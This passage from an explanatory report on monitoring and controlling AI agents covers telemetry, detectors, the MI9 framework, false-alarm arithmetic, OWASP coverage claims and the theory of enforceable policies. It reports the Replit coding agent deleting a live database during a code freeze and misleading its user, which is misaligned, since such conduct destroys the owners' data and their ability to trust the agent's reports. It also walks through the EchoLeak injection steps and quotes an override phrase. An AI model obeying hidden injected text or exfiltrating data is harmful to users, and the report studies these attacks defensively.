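| Policy decision | Allow, under the rule for new accounts | `event.action`, `security_rule.name` (Kubernetes proposal) | Custom field |
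| Approval | clerk-09, for this order and account only | Custom field | Custom field |

A monitoring tool that already reads OCSF can store this event with the company's other records, but its existing rules won't use the fields under `unmapped` until someone extends those rules. OpenTelemetry's names may also change, since it still labels its AI conventions as in development. It has moved these conventions to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*.

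Evidence of the approval should come from the system where the clerk gave it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence that they did. The same caution applies to the "reasoning" field in OWASP's example event, which contains an explanation of why the agent made the call.

A trace can also prevent an analyst from misreading what an agent did. In Kubernetes' worked example, an agent asks to delete a customer's data, and a gateway in front of the tool refuses because the user's role lacks that privilege. The agent's span for the tool call ends with the status "OK", while the gateway's span shows an error. The policy check has the action "deny" and the outcome "success", which means that the check worked and denied the request. An analyst who read only the agent's span, or who took "success" to mean permission,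 would conclude that the agent had deleted the data.

OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Under the default settings, an investigator could see that the agent drafted a payment but not which account it would go to. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace.

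Investigators also need assurance that nobody has altered the record. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* describes a Merkle-chained log, in which cryptographic fingerprints link the entries so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and system events. Signatures and chains can reveal a later change, but they can't correct an event that the agent program recorded wrongly.

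### How detectors use the record

A classifier scores text for specific content, such as an injected instruction or a card number. In another of Kubernetes' examples, a gateway blocks an email because its body contains a US Social Security number and a credit card number. Classifiers are simple to attach to an agent's inputs and outputs, but Microsoft notes that they often receive only isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read. That context matters because a bank account number, for example, is normal in a supplier's invoice but worrying in a reply to a stranger.

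A second language model can act as a judge, reading the task and the record of the run and assessing whether the run fits the task. It could notice, for instance, that the accounts-payable agent has promised a supplier payment terms the company doesn't offer, which no simple pattern would match. The judge is slow, though. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting agents that wrongly report success, reports that a call to a judge takes about 4,000 milliseconds, compared with 1.19 milliseconds for a small conventional detector.

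Rules over sequences look at several events together. Ferrando uses an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident, and allows a repair only under this condition:

repair → (approval within the last 6 steps) ∧ (checkpoint within the last 3 steps)

A checkpoint is a saved state to return to. Only events that reach the monitor count as steps, so filtering out some events to save space makes an old approval look more recent. The monitor must also match each event to the right case. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers in a test, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. For the accounts-payable agent, the same mistake would let a clerk's approval of one supplier's new account count as approval for every supplier's new account.

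A drift detector compares recent behaviour with a usual pattern, so nobody has to describe the harmful sequence in advance. One measure that Wang and colleagues use is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the current mix of actions, B is the usual mix and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, B) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(B ‖ M)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's calls are usually 40% reading email, 40% looking up orders, 15% drafting payments and 5% replying. If lookups fall to 10% and replies rise to 35%, the divergence is about 0.16. Somebody still has to decide whether 0.16 deserves attention, because a week of delivery disputes could produce the same shift as an attack.

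### MI9: six mechanisms in one framework

MI9 combines rules over sequences and drift detection with ways to restrict the agent. It sits on top of an existing agent and has six mechanisms:

1. The Agency-Risk Index determines how closely to watch each agent. The team scores twelve features from 0 to 3, in three groups of four: autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent retains between sessions).
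2. The telemetry schema records actions and messages between agents, as well as "cognitive" events such as setting a goal or reading memory.
3. Continuous authorisation reconsiders the agent's permissions as its goals change. If a retail banking agent starts configuring systems, MI9 withdraws its administrative rights.
4. The conformance engine checks sequences of events against rules.
5. Drift detection keeps a separate usual pattern for each goal, so a legitimate change of task doesn't look like misbehaviour. It treats drift as a risk factor rather than as a violation.
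6. Graduated containment restricts the agent in four steps.

Since the three groups carry equal weight, the index is the total score divided by 36. If the accounts-payable agent scored 15, its index would be 0.42, which falls in the second of four tiers. The index measures how freely an agent works, not what it could damage, so an agent that edits the canteen menu and one that edits the payroll could score the same. Wang and colleagues later give the money at risk and the difficulty of recovery as example factors for choosing a containment level.

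The conformance engine uses finite-state machines, small programs that move between named states as events arrive. In the paper's example of a bank transfer, the machine moves from "idle" to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer. Otherwise, it can report a violation. The example doesn't establish whether the transfer is held during those 60 seconds. If the agent program doesn't hold it, the machine reports the violation a minute after the payment.

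Wang and colleagues claim that events arriving outside the engine's time window may cause it to miss violations but never to report false ones. Their own example seems to contradict this. If the manager approved in time but the network delayed the event, the machine would report a violation that had not happened.

The containment levels are the most distinctive part of the design. Shutting down a trading agent mid-task could expose the bank to losses, so MI9 reserves termination for critical violations that lesser measures fail to control. The last column applies the levels to the accounts-payable agent.

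| Level | What changes | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | The agent keeps working, with more recording and human checks on high-risk decisions | A clerk inspects every draft to a new account |
| 2. Planning intervention | It finishes current tasks but starts no new plans until someone reviews it | It completes the open invoice and takes no others |
| 3. Tool restriction | It loses some tools or gets read-only versions | It can look up orders but not draft payments |
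| 4. Isolation | It runs in a controlled environment with simulated tool results | It "drafts" payments that never reach the finance system |

The evidence for MI9 is weak because its test involved no real agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, generated the 1,033 scenarios. A larger Gemini model wrote the logs for each monitoring framework, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the logs. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, against 93.98% for a combination of OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent. But a model that writes a framework's logs may reproduce what the framework is supposed to do rather than what it would do.

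The reported false positive rate of 0.0121% is also easy to misread, because Wang and colleagues divide false alarms by the number of detections instead of the usual number of harmless cases. Only 362 of the 1,033 scenarios were harmless, so attacks made up about 65% of the test. Many of those attacks were not the kind MI9 is designed to catch. The test included 111 cases of data poisoning, although the paper puts harms from data outside its scope. It included only nine cases of privilege escalation, one of MI9's main targets.

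Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 needs testing on live systems and against deliberate attacks on it. They also note that some agent products expose mainly their actions, so MI9 would miss the cognitive events that distinguish it from ordinary monitoring.

### Why most alerts may be false

Attacks are rare among real tool calls, which limits every detector. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate, rather than the share of attacks caught, limits an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are.

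Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are true: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

At five minutes per alert, the security team would have about 84 hours of work each day. The next table changes only the detector.

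| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

Cutting false alarms helps much more than catching every attack. Many teams would prefer the last detector to the first because people could read its alerts, even though it misses three attacks a day instead of one every two days.

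Published scores can understate a detector's false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), about 60% of a judge model's alerts would be right if 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, fewer than 0.2% of its alerts would be right at the same error rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged about 12% of benign runs but 39% of "hard negatives", the more difficult harmless cases. A team therefore can't assume that a false alarm rate from someone else's test will hold for its own agents.

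### Making the alerts useful

One response to the base-rate problem is to combine signals. If two detectors each had the rates in the first row and made mistakes independently, alerting only when both fired would catch about nine attacks a day, with ten false alarms. But real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. An unusual but legitimate email from a new supplier might set off both a classifier and a drift detector. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, 500 false alarms a day would remain.

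Combined systems can still do well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which covers security alerts in general rather than agents, describes a system that kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. The paper attributes this result to a policy that set in advance which alerts a language model could close.

Another reply is to raise alerts only for risky actions. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 daily calls draft payments, send email outside the company or write to memory, and all ten malicious calls are among them. The original detector would then produce about 20 false alerts and 9.5 true ones a day. The company needs a threat model to choose which actions can raise alerts, and an attack through any other action would appear only in the log.

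A team can also wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting is reasonable while an agent is only reading documents, but much less reasonable once it has requested a money transfer.

The company can also pass a detector's score to a policy engine as evidence instead of sending it to a person. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification allows this through the annotations in the policy input. If a supplier's email has a high injection score, the engine might allow an acknowledgement as usual but send any payment draft to a clerk. A false alarm then delays the clerk briefly. It is safest to let a score add restrictions but never remove them, so that the ordinary rules still apply when the detector misses an attack.

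### When a response comes too late

A monitor can prevent an action only if the agent program holds the action until the verdict arrives. Ferrando separates these held decisions from passive observations, which include any event the program reports after sending a request. A verdict on a passive observation can stop the next action, but not the one observed. In MI9's synthetic test, the framework detected nearly all attempted violations but stopped only about 58% of them.

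Like a reference monitor, Ferrando's design can guarantee prevention only if no action bypasses the check and the check fails closed. The monitor must also handle actions one at a time. If the accounts-payable agent may draft up to £10,000 a day and two drafts of £6,000 arrive together, the monitor could check each against a running total of zero and allow both. Work that the agent hands to an outside agent is even harder to stop, because progress reports from that agent don't give the company control over it.

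Predicting a harmful action would give defenders more time, but *PreAct-Bench* (2026) found no model that did this reliably enough for practical use.

A held action creates a different problem if the monitor cannot leave a violation state. If the agent must never request an unapproved repair, for example, one blocked request puts the monitor in that state, and it may then refuse properly approved repairs as well. Ferrando suggests checking instead whether the current request is allowed, given what has taken effect. The blocked attempt stays in the log. Resetting the monitor is risky because it can erase approvals and withdrawals that later decisions depend on.

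### What undoing an action requires

When a response comes after the action, the company has to reverse or repair the effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes "rollback hooks" among an agent's runtime safeguards. A hook is only a place to start the reversal. The company also needs a copy of the earlier state, a reverse operation that the outside system supports, and an account with permission to carry it out, which shouldn't belong to the agent under suspicion.

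| Action by the accounts-payable agent | Possible repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a payment | Delete the draft | An alert before a clerk releases it |
| Drafts a payment that a clerk then releases | Ask the bank to recover the money | Speed and the bank's cooperation, with no guarantee of success |
| Sends confidential prices to a supplier | Send a correction or a request to delete them | Nothing can make the supplier forget the prices |
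| Stores a false note about a supplier | Restore the earlier note | Saved versions, and a record of each case that used the false one |

The false note could take the most work to repair, even though it looks harmless, because every draft and reply based on it may also be wrong, and restoring the note does not correct them. An investigator could find them only if the agent's records listed which notes it had read before each action, so the company has to start recording this before anything goes wrong.

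## Does covering a framework show that an agent is protected?

Vendors often describe their security products by the framework entries they cover. Palo Alto Networks, for example, claims "mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks" in its post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*. Companies make a similar claim about their own agents when they mark every framework entry as addressed. Such a claim can be accurate and still leave a buyer unsure whether the product would stop a given attack, because a control has to recognise and stop particular instances of a danger that the framework describes only in general terms.

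### From one entry to a working control

Agent Goal Hijack is the first entry in OWASP's Agentic Top 10. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, defines it as an attacker manipulating an agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions. The attacker can use prompt injection, deceptive tool outputs, malicious files, forged messages between agents or poisoned outside data. The closest entry in OWASP's threat guide is T6, goal manipulation. Against it, OWASP recommends validating the agent's plans, limiting how the agent reflects on its own work, and having a second model check the agent's behaviour and flag "significant goal deviations".

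A team that wants to protect the accounts-payable agent with this advice needs six things:

| A working control needs | What the T6 entry supplies | What the team still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A place to act | A stage, the agent's planning | Which interception point to use, such as just before a tool call |
| Data to inspect | The agent's behaviour | Whether the second model sees the clerk's request, the supplier's email and the draft payment |
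| A decision rule | A "significant" deviation from the goal | Which actions count as a deviation when the task is paying invoices |
| A measured error rate | Nothing | How many hijacks the check misses, and how many ordinary invoices it flags |
| An owner | Nothing | Who maintains the rule and answers its alerts |
| A response | A flag | Whether to hold the draft, ask a clerk or end the session |

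The team still has to define "significant", which is most of the work. If the agent emails a supplier to ask for a missing order number, it is doing its task, but if it emails the same supplier the company's confidential prices, an attacker has probably hijacked it. Both emails are replies to a supplier, so the team has to write and test a rule based on what the message contains. The second model may also need to read the supplier's original email to judge the reply, which would expose that model to the injected text too.

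LatticeFlow divides the ten entries into 41 controls, four of them for goal hijack, and links the controls to evaluations that an agent passes or fails. The evaluations add a measurement to the list of risks, but their results depend on which attacks they include.

In his conference talk *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, security architect Christian Schneider recommends giving each control a bypass rate, because he thinks pass or fail is the wrong scale for controls that work only some of the time. In his example, a classifier blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail on the agent's goal blocks about 70%. He gives no source for these figures, so they are only illustrative. A checklist would tick both controls regardless of how much their failures overlap. If they fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack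 that beats the classifier also beats the guardrail, 15% do.

### How a tool can cover every category and stop few attacks

A category contains many variants of an attack, and a vendor can claim to cover the category with a rule for only one. OWASP's guide gives five scenarios for goal manipulation. The table compares them with a simple filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" in the user's message.

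| Scenario | What the attacker does | Would the filter catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct plan injection | Tells a chatbot to drop its instructions and misuse its tools | Often, if the wording is familiar |
| Gradual plan injection | Adds small sub-goals until the agent drifts from its task | Unlikely, since no single message looks hostile |
| Indirect plan injection | Hides instructions in a tool's output | No, because the filter reads only the user's message |
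| Reflection loop trap | Sets off endless self-analysis that uses up resources | Unlikely |
| Meta-learning injection | Corrupts the way the agent improves itself | Unlikely |

A vendor could accurately describe this filter as a control against goal hijack, but it would give the accounts-payable agent almost no protection. That agent's users are the company's own clerks. The likely attackers write to the shared mailbox, and the agent receives their text as a tool result.

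A coverage score and a measure of protection are different calculations:

coverage = categories with at least one rule ÷ all categories

protection = Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all attacks that fall in category i, and sᵢ is the share of those attacks that the tool stops. Suppose 60% of attacks on an agent are goal hijacks and nine other categories make up the other 40%. A tool with one weak rule per category, each stopping 10% of attacks, has 100% coverage and 10% protection. A second tool covers only goal hijacks but stops 70% of them, so it has 10% coverage and 42% protection. A coverage score uses neither p nor s, so it can rank a tool higher even though it stops fewer attacks. Few companies know the real values of p for their agents.

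### What ATT&CK labels meant in commercial products

The best evidence on coverage claims comes from ordinary computer security, where vendors have long advertised their products' coverage of ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attacks. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge the products they had installed.

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined three commercial products that detect attacks on computers. They collected each product's detection rules in October 2022 and counted how many of ATT&CK's 191 techniques had at least one rule. They then repeated the count using only rules the vendor had scored as high risk or above.

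| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Techniques covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

Coverage fell by about half for the two products with risk scores. This drop matters because analysts are less likely to investigate alerts from low-scoring rules.

The number of rules per technique also varied widely. About 10% to 13% of techniques had a single rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique. Virkud and colleagues reproduce a Carbon Black rule for "Indicator Removal", the technique of destroying evidence, that detects one particular Windows program clearing a log. An attacker who erased the log another way wouldn't trigger the rule, yet that rule alone would be enough to count the technique as covered. One rule can also have several technique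 labels, and a Splunk rule in the study had six.

The researchers looked at 37 threats, such as named malware and known software flaws, that appeared in the rules of at least two of the products. Vendors often gave different ATT&CK labels to rules for the same threat, and each choice was defensible. Two products could therefore detect the same attack and receive credit for different techniques. A company that bought all three products would have had rules for 138 of the 191 techniques, or 72%. Some of that gain might come from differences in labelling rather than better detection.

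A higher score can mean a worse product. None of the three had a rule for the remaining 53 techniques. The researchers judged the available detection methods ineffective for 21 of them, and MITRE acknowledges the difficulty in its entries for 14 of those. A vendor could raise its score by writing rules for those 21 techniques, but its customers would get more false alarms.

Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK helps analysts understand an alert but is a poor measure of what a product can detect. They studied rules and labels rather than launching attacks, so their results don't show what share of attacks each product would stop. Their data also predates today's AI agents and concerns ordinary software. The same problem probably affects agent security products, because their vendors label their own rules in much the same way. It may be worse with OWASP's list, since a product can cover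 all ten of its broad categories with ten rules.

### Threats that STRIDE users overlooked

A company may also feel protected because its team has worked through a recognised method. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many threats 57 final-year master's students in computer science found with STRIDE.

In the main part of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams on a system for publishing newspapers online. They applied STRIDE using a catalogue of typical threats for each category. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and marked the teams' reports against them. On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, overlooked 38.7 and reported 4.9 incorrect ones.

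In total, the ten teams found 211 of 598 applicable threats, or about 35%. Of the threats they reported, 81% were correct. A team that used STRIDE carefully could therefore produce a mostly correct list that left out most of the applicable threats.

The teams' results also differed greatly. One found 53 correct threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer on the task didn't find more correct threats. Knowing that a team used STRIDE, and for how long, is therefore not enough to tell how many of the threats it found.

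Students may do worse than experienced practitioners, although Scandariato and colleagues note that these students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly receive. The experts also treated STRIDE's catalogue as the full set of threats, so the study couldn't count dangers outside it. The study also counted trivial and disastrous threats equally, so overlooking 65% of the threats doesn't mean overlooking 65% of the possible harm.

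*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of analysing threats in an industrial case study, one that considers risk from the start and one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether each attack was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers found no difference in productivity. The advantage of considering risk first was in which threats people found, which a count of threats or completed rows would not have shown.

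Both studies concern ordinary software. There seems to be no comparable trial in which teams apply MAESTRO, OWASP's guide or ATLAS to an AI agent and independent experts count the threats they miss. Teams could miss more threats with an agent, because it adds some that the students' catalogue did not contain. Tools such as TITO now generate threats automatically, which could reduce the number missed, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

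### EchoLeak: a known risk and a missing barrier

Two well-known cases from 2025 show how much a named risk helps in practice. Researchers at Aim Labs found the EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant and demonstrated an attack. Schneider describes it in these steps:

1. The attacker sends an email with invisible text that contains instructions for the AI. The recipient doesn't need to open it.
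2. Days later, the user asks Copilot to summarise recent emails, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the others.
3. The hidden text tells Copilot to include an image in its answer, with the most sensitive email content written into the image's web address.
4. The user's browser tries to load the image and so sends that content to the attacker.

OWASP had already listed this risk before EchoLeak became public. Its taxonomy of agent threats, released four months earlier in February 2025, included goal manipulation, and its 2025 list for language-model applications ranked prompt injection first. Copilot also had a classifier meant to catch injected prompts, so an auditor using a checklist before the attack could have correctly recorded that a control for prompt injection existed.

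According to Schneider, every component would have passed its own review. The system authenticated incoming email, filtered what it retrieved, restricted access to the model and checked the permissions of its tools. But nothing reliably stopped private text from leaving the system inside an image URL.

He argues that a list of approved network destinations would cover EchoLeak and several similar attacks. But one of his attack diagrams includes an "EchoLeak style" route through an address on an approved content network, so the list might not be enough. A stricter rule would stop the browser from automatically loading any image whose address the model wrote, whether or not the injection was detected.

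Schneider also recommends checking whether a design combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information outside. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and FORGE's email rule blocks it. Copilot had all three, and so does the accounts-payable agent. A team could learn this in a few minutes from a diagram of the agent, whether or not it had covered every entry in a list.

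Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak weakness on its own servers after researchers reported it. In December 2025, OWASP cited EchoLeak as an example of Agent Goal Hijack.

### Replit: an agent that deleted a live database

The second case, from July 2025, involved no attacker. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from a software security vendor, describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then misled its user about what had happened.

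OWASP's February taxonomy had an entry close to this, T7, which covers misaligned and deceptive behaviour, where an agent takes harmful actions without an attacker's direct input. OWASP's mitigations for it include enforcing policy restrictions and requiring a person to confirm high-risk actions. The 2025 list for language-model applications also included excessive agency. The Agentic Top 10 later placed the incident under "Rogue Agents".

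It is harder to establish which control was missing, because Cycode's summary isn't a technical investigation. If the freeze existed only as an instruction in the agent's prompt, nothing outside the model enforced it. Removing the agent's write access to the production database during the freeze would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided to do. A confirmation step might also have worked, as long as the agent couldn't give the confirmation itself. If Replit had such a control and it failed, the lesson would be to test that control.

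The label "Rogue Agents" would not have helped anyone choose between these remedies, because it draws attention to the agent's motives, and the most dependable remedy is an ordinary database permission. An engineer who started from "excessive agency" would probably have found that remedy sooner.

OWASP presents the Agentic Top 10 as a response to incidents like these and attaches an example to most of its entries. The examples are good evidence that the entries describe real dangers, but weak evidence that using the list would have prevented the incidents, because OWASP sorted the cases after they happened. Almost any incident can also fit into a broad category. Schneider puts data theft through an approved content network under tool misuse, although OWASP files EchoLeak under goal hijack.

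### What the frameworks' defenders claim

Framework maintainers can fairly reply that they never promised protection. OWASP (2025) describes its mission as giving organisations guidance and tools for securing AI systems. In its threat guide, it tells readers to address general application threats "in your own threat model". Along with the Agentic Top 10, OWASP announced "Mitigation Accelerators", a partnership with the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research to turn research into working guardrails, which suggests that the list does not already supply them.

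OWASP's own publicity makes this defence less convincing. In its launch post, OWASP calls the list "The Benchmark for Agentic Security" and offers organisations "recognition" and "certification" for putting it into practice, but doesn't explain what the certification would test. If organisations earn it by showing a control for each entry, buyers will read it as evidence of protection.

The defenders' better argument is that without a framework, a team that buys controls by instinct may guard the wrong thing. For example, it may filter clerks' messages when the attackers write as suppliers. The definition of goal hijack includes tool outputs and outside data among the routes, so someone who had read it would have asked whether the filter checked them. Schneider uses OWASP's list in this way. He first traces attacks through the parts of a system, since he considers the list without that tracing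 "a checklist with no map", and then uses the list to name each step and look up possible mitigations.

Broad coverage also has some value when an attack spans several categories. In one of Schneider's scenarios, a customer sends a ticket containing a hidden instruction to a system of four customer service agents. The agent that receives tickets passes the instruction on, and the agent that handles transactions changes an account without authorization. A supervising agent records everything as legitimate because each agent followed the agreed protocol. Schneider matches parts of this attack to six of the ten OWASP entries.

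If an attack had to get past six independent controls and each stopped 10% of attempts, together they would stop 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Assuming independence probably overstates the total, but a vendor with modest controls in every category could still stop more long attacks than any one of its controls would alone.

Gaps in coverage are more informative than ticks because they raise specific questions about the agent, while teams tend to stop discussing a threat once it is ticked. If the accounts-payable agent keeps notes on suppliers and the company has no control for memory poisoning, the team can ask who is able to write those notes. The gap might be harmless, for instance if only staff can.

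### Results that would settle the dispute

A trial could separately test two claims in this disagreement. One is that using a framework leads people to build safer agents. Researchers could give many teams the same agent, budget and hours, and randomly assign each team to work with or without a particular framework. Independent attackers who didn't know which teams had used the framework would then try to make each agent do something harmful. The researchers would also have to check that the agents still did their jobs, because a team could stop every attack by removing all its agent's tools.

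Such a trial would need to be large. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, the number of correct threats had a standard deviation of 13.8 between teams. A standard calculation based on that figure suggests that a trial would need about 30 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of ten threats. The study had only ten teams in its main part. Detecting a difference in successful attacks might require more or fewer teams, depending on how much the number of attacks varied.

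The other claim is that a higher coverage score indicates better protection. Researchers could test it by running attack variants that the makers had not seen against a range of products, then comparing the share of attacks each product stopped with the share of framework entries it claimed to cover. They would have to report false alarms too, since a product that blocked everything would otherwise rank first.

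If products with higher coverage consistently stopped more of these attacks at a similar false alarm rate, buyers could reasonably use coverage as a shortcut. If coverage were unrelated to how many attacks a product stopped, a claim to cover all ten risks would show only how the vendor had labelled its features. Frameworks could still pass the first trial in that case, because a list can help a team design an agent even if it is no use for scoring products.

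## Which threats can runtime controls stop, and at what cost?

A coverage score also doesn't establish whether any product of a given kind could stop a given threat. Some rules are impossible to enforce by watching an agent and halting it, and computer scientists identified which ones long before language-model agents existed. For the other rules, researchers have begun to measure how many attacks the controls stop and how much less useful work the agents get done.

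### The rules a halting monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms, including reference monitors and firewalls, that observe a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. (Fred Schneider is a computer scientist at Cornell University, not the security architect Christian Schneider.) The paper shows that letting the program try something else instead of terminating it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. A policy engine that refuses a tool call and lets the agent continue can therefore enforce no more than these mechanisms can. All of them can base a decision only on what the program has done so far and the step it is about to take, not on what it will do later or what it would have done with different input.

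A rule therefore has to meet three conditions before such a monitor can enforce it:

1. The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it to other runs.
2. Once a partial run is unacceptable, no continuation can make it acceptable.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. They state that some "bad thing" never happens. If G is the set of acceptable runs and σ[..i] is the first i steps of a run σ, then:

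σ ∉ G ⇒ for some i, σ[..i]τ ∉ G for every continuation τ

At step i, the monitor has enough information to determine that nothing later could make the run acceptable. It can prevent the harm only if it determines this before the harmful step takes effect.

A runtime control can enforce the rule "Never pay an unapproved account" because the violation appears in a single tool call, when the accounts-payable agent proposes a payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. The rule can also depend on earlier steps, such as an approval in the same case, since Basin and colleagues (2012) count history-based access rules as enforceable.

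A runtime monitor can't enforce a rule like "finish the task". An agent that hasn't finished might still do so on the next step, so no partial run proves a violation. Fred Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can simply stop. Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. If the agent must answer a supplier within a day, the monitor can detect that it hasn't, but can't prevent the deadline from passing. If the rule limits the agent to 50 steps, the monitor could halt it at step 49, which would satisfy the rule but leave the invoice unpaid.

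"Reveal nothing about customer data" fails the first condition. Suppose the agent tells a supplier that payment will arrive on Friday. If it would have said Friday whatever the company's customers owed, the message reveals nothing about them. If it would have said Monday had a large customer paid on time, the supplier can learn something from the date. The message is the same in both cases, and the difference lies in a run that never took place. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the requirement for agents as a comparison:

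d(messages if the secret is s₀, messages if the secret is s₁) ≤ δ

Here d is the statistical distance between the two sets of possible outgoing messages, and the condition must hold for every pair of secrets in every context. They use the condition as a yardstick and don't claim that their own system, also called PACE, meets it.

Designers instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. In Fred Schneider's example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. This rule prevents leaks from files but also blocks every harmless message after a read. FORGE, the system that tracks influence through a graph of events, uses labels to make finer distinctions, but harmless actions can still inherit a label. Labels can also miss leaks. PACE compares outgoing text with registered secrets in several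 encodings, but its designers acknowledge that this doesn't catch a paraphrase or translation.

Ferrando proves a more general limit. If two histories look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with the same information can be right about both. A monitor can refuse every request it cannot identify as safe, but then it refuses some safe requests.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can insert actions, or suppress them without ending the run. If an agent forgot to send a notice, a monitor that can insert actions could send it, whereas one that can only halt the run could only stop the agent from doing anything else.

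### Sorting OWASP's threats

The same test helps sort the 17 threats in OWASP's guide, although OWASP doesn't group them this way and several could go in more than one row.

| What can deal with it | OWASP's threats | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule, checked before the action | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T12 poisoned communication; T16 protocol abuse | The violation shows in the call, the sender's credentials or a running total |
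| Monitoring | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations; T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned or deceptive behaviour; T9 identity spoofing; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | Each step may be a permitted one, and only its content, its order or a change in habits looks wrong |
| Design or people | T8 untraceable actions; T10 overwhelmed reviewers; T15 manipulation of users; T17 supply chain compromise | The weakness lies in missing records, a tired or trusting person, or a component that was already compromised on arrival |

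Identity spoofing is in the second row because someone who steals a valid token can pass any check of that token. Poisoned communication is in the first row because a credential check would stop forged messages that lack valid credentials. However, it would not stop an authenticated agent from sending false information.

Most threats in the monitoring row are causes of harm, such as the hijacking of an agent, and rules can still block their effects, such as a fraudulent payment the agent attempts. Advocates of enforcement and advocates of monitoring disagree partly because rules seem far more effective when judged by the fraudulent payments they stop than by the hijackings they stop.

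Misplaced trust in the agent is harder to control because a person takes the harmful action. In OWASP's example, a user pays into an attacker's account. The agent calls no payment tool, so a rule on that tool never runs. Better explanations from the agent may not help. Qi and colleagues note that such explanations make an agent easier to audit but can lead people to trust it too much if they misrepresent what it did.

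Adding a human reviewer has its own limits. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated an agent under an attacker's complete control, with a reviewer and no policy engine. The reviewer began by catching 90% of forbidden requests. Because the agent kept asking, a severe action got through in every simulated episode. When the researchers assumed that the reviewer never tired, it still happened in 92.6% of episodes. The reviewer was a set of assumptions rather than a person, but the arithmetic applies to people too. Someone who misses one bad request in ten has an 88% chance of approving at least one in 20 attempts:

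1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

When the system allowed only one approval request per episode and automatically refused the rest, the share of episodes with severe actions fell to 17.3%. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell by 4.1 percentage points.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

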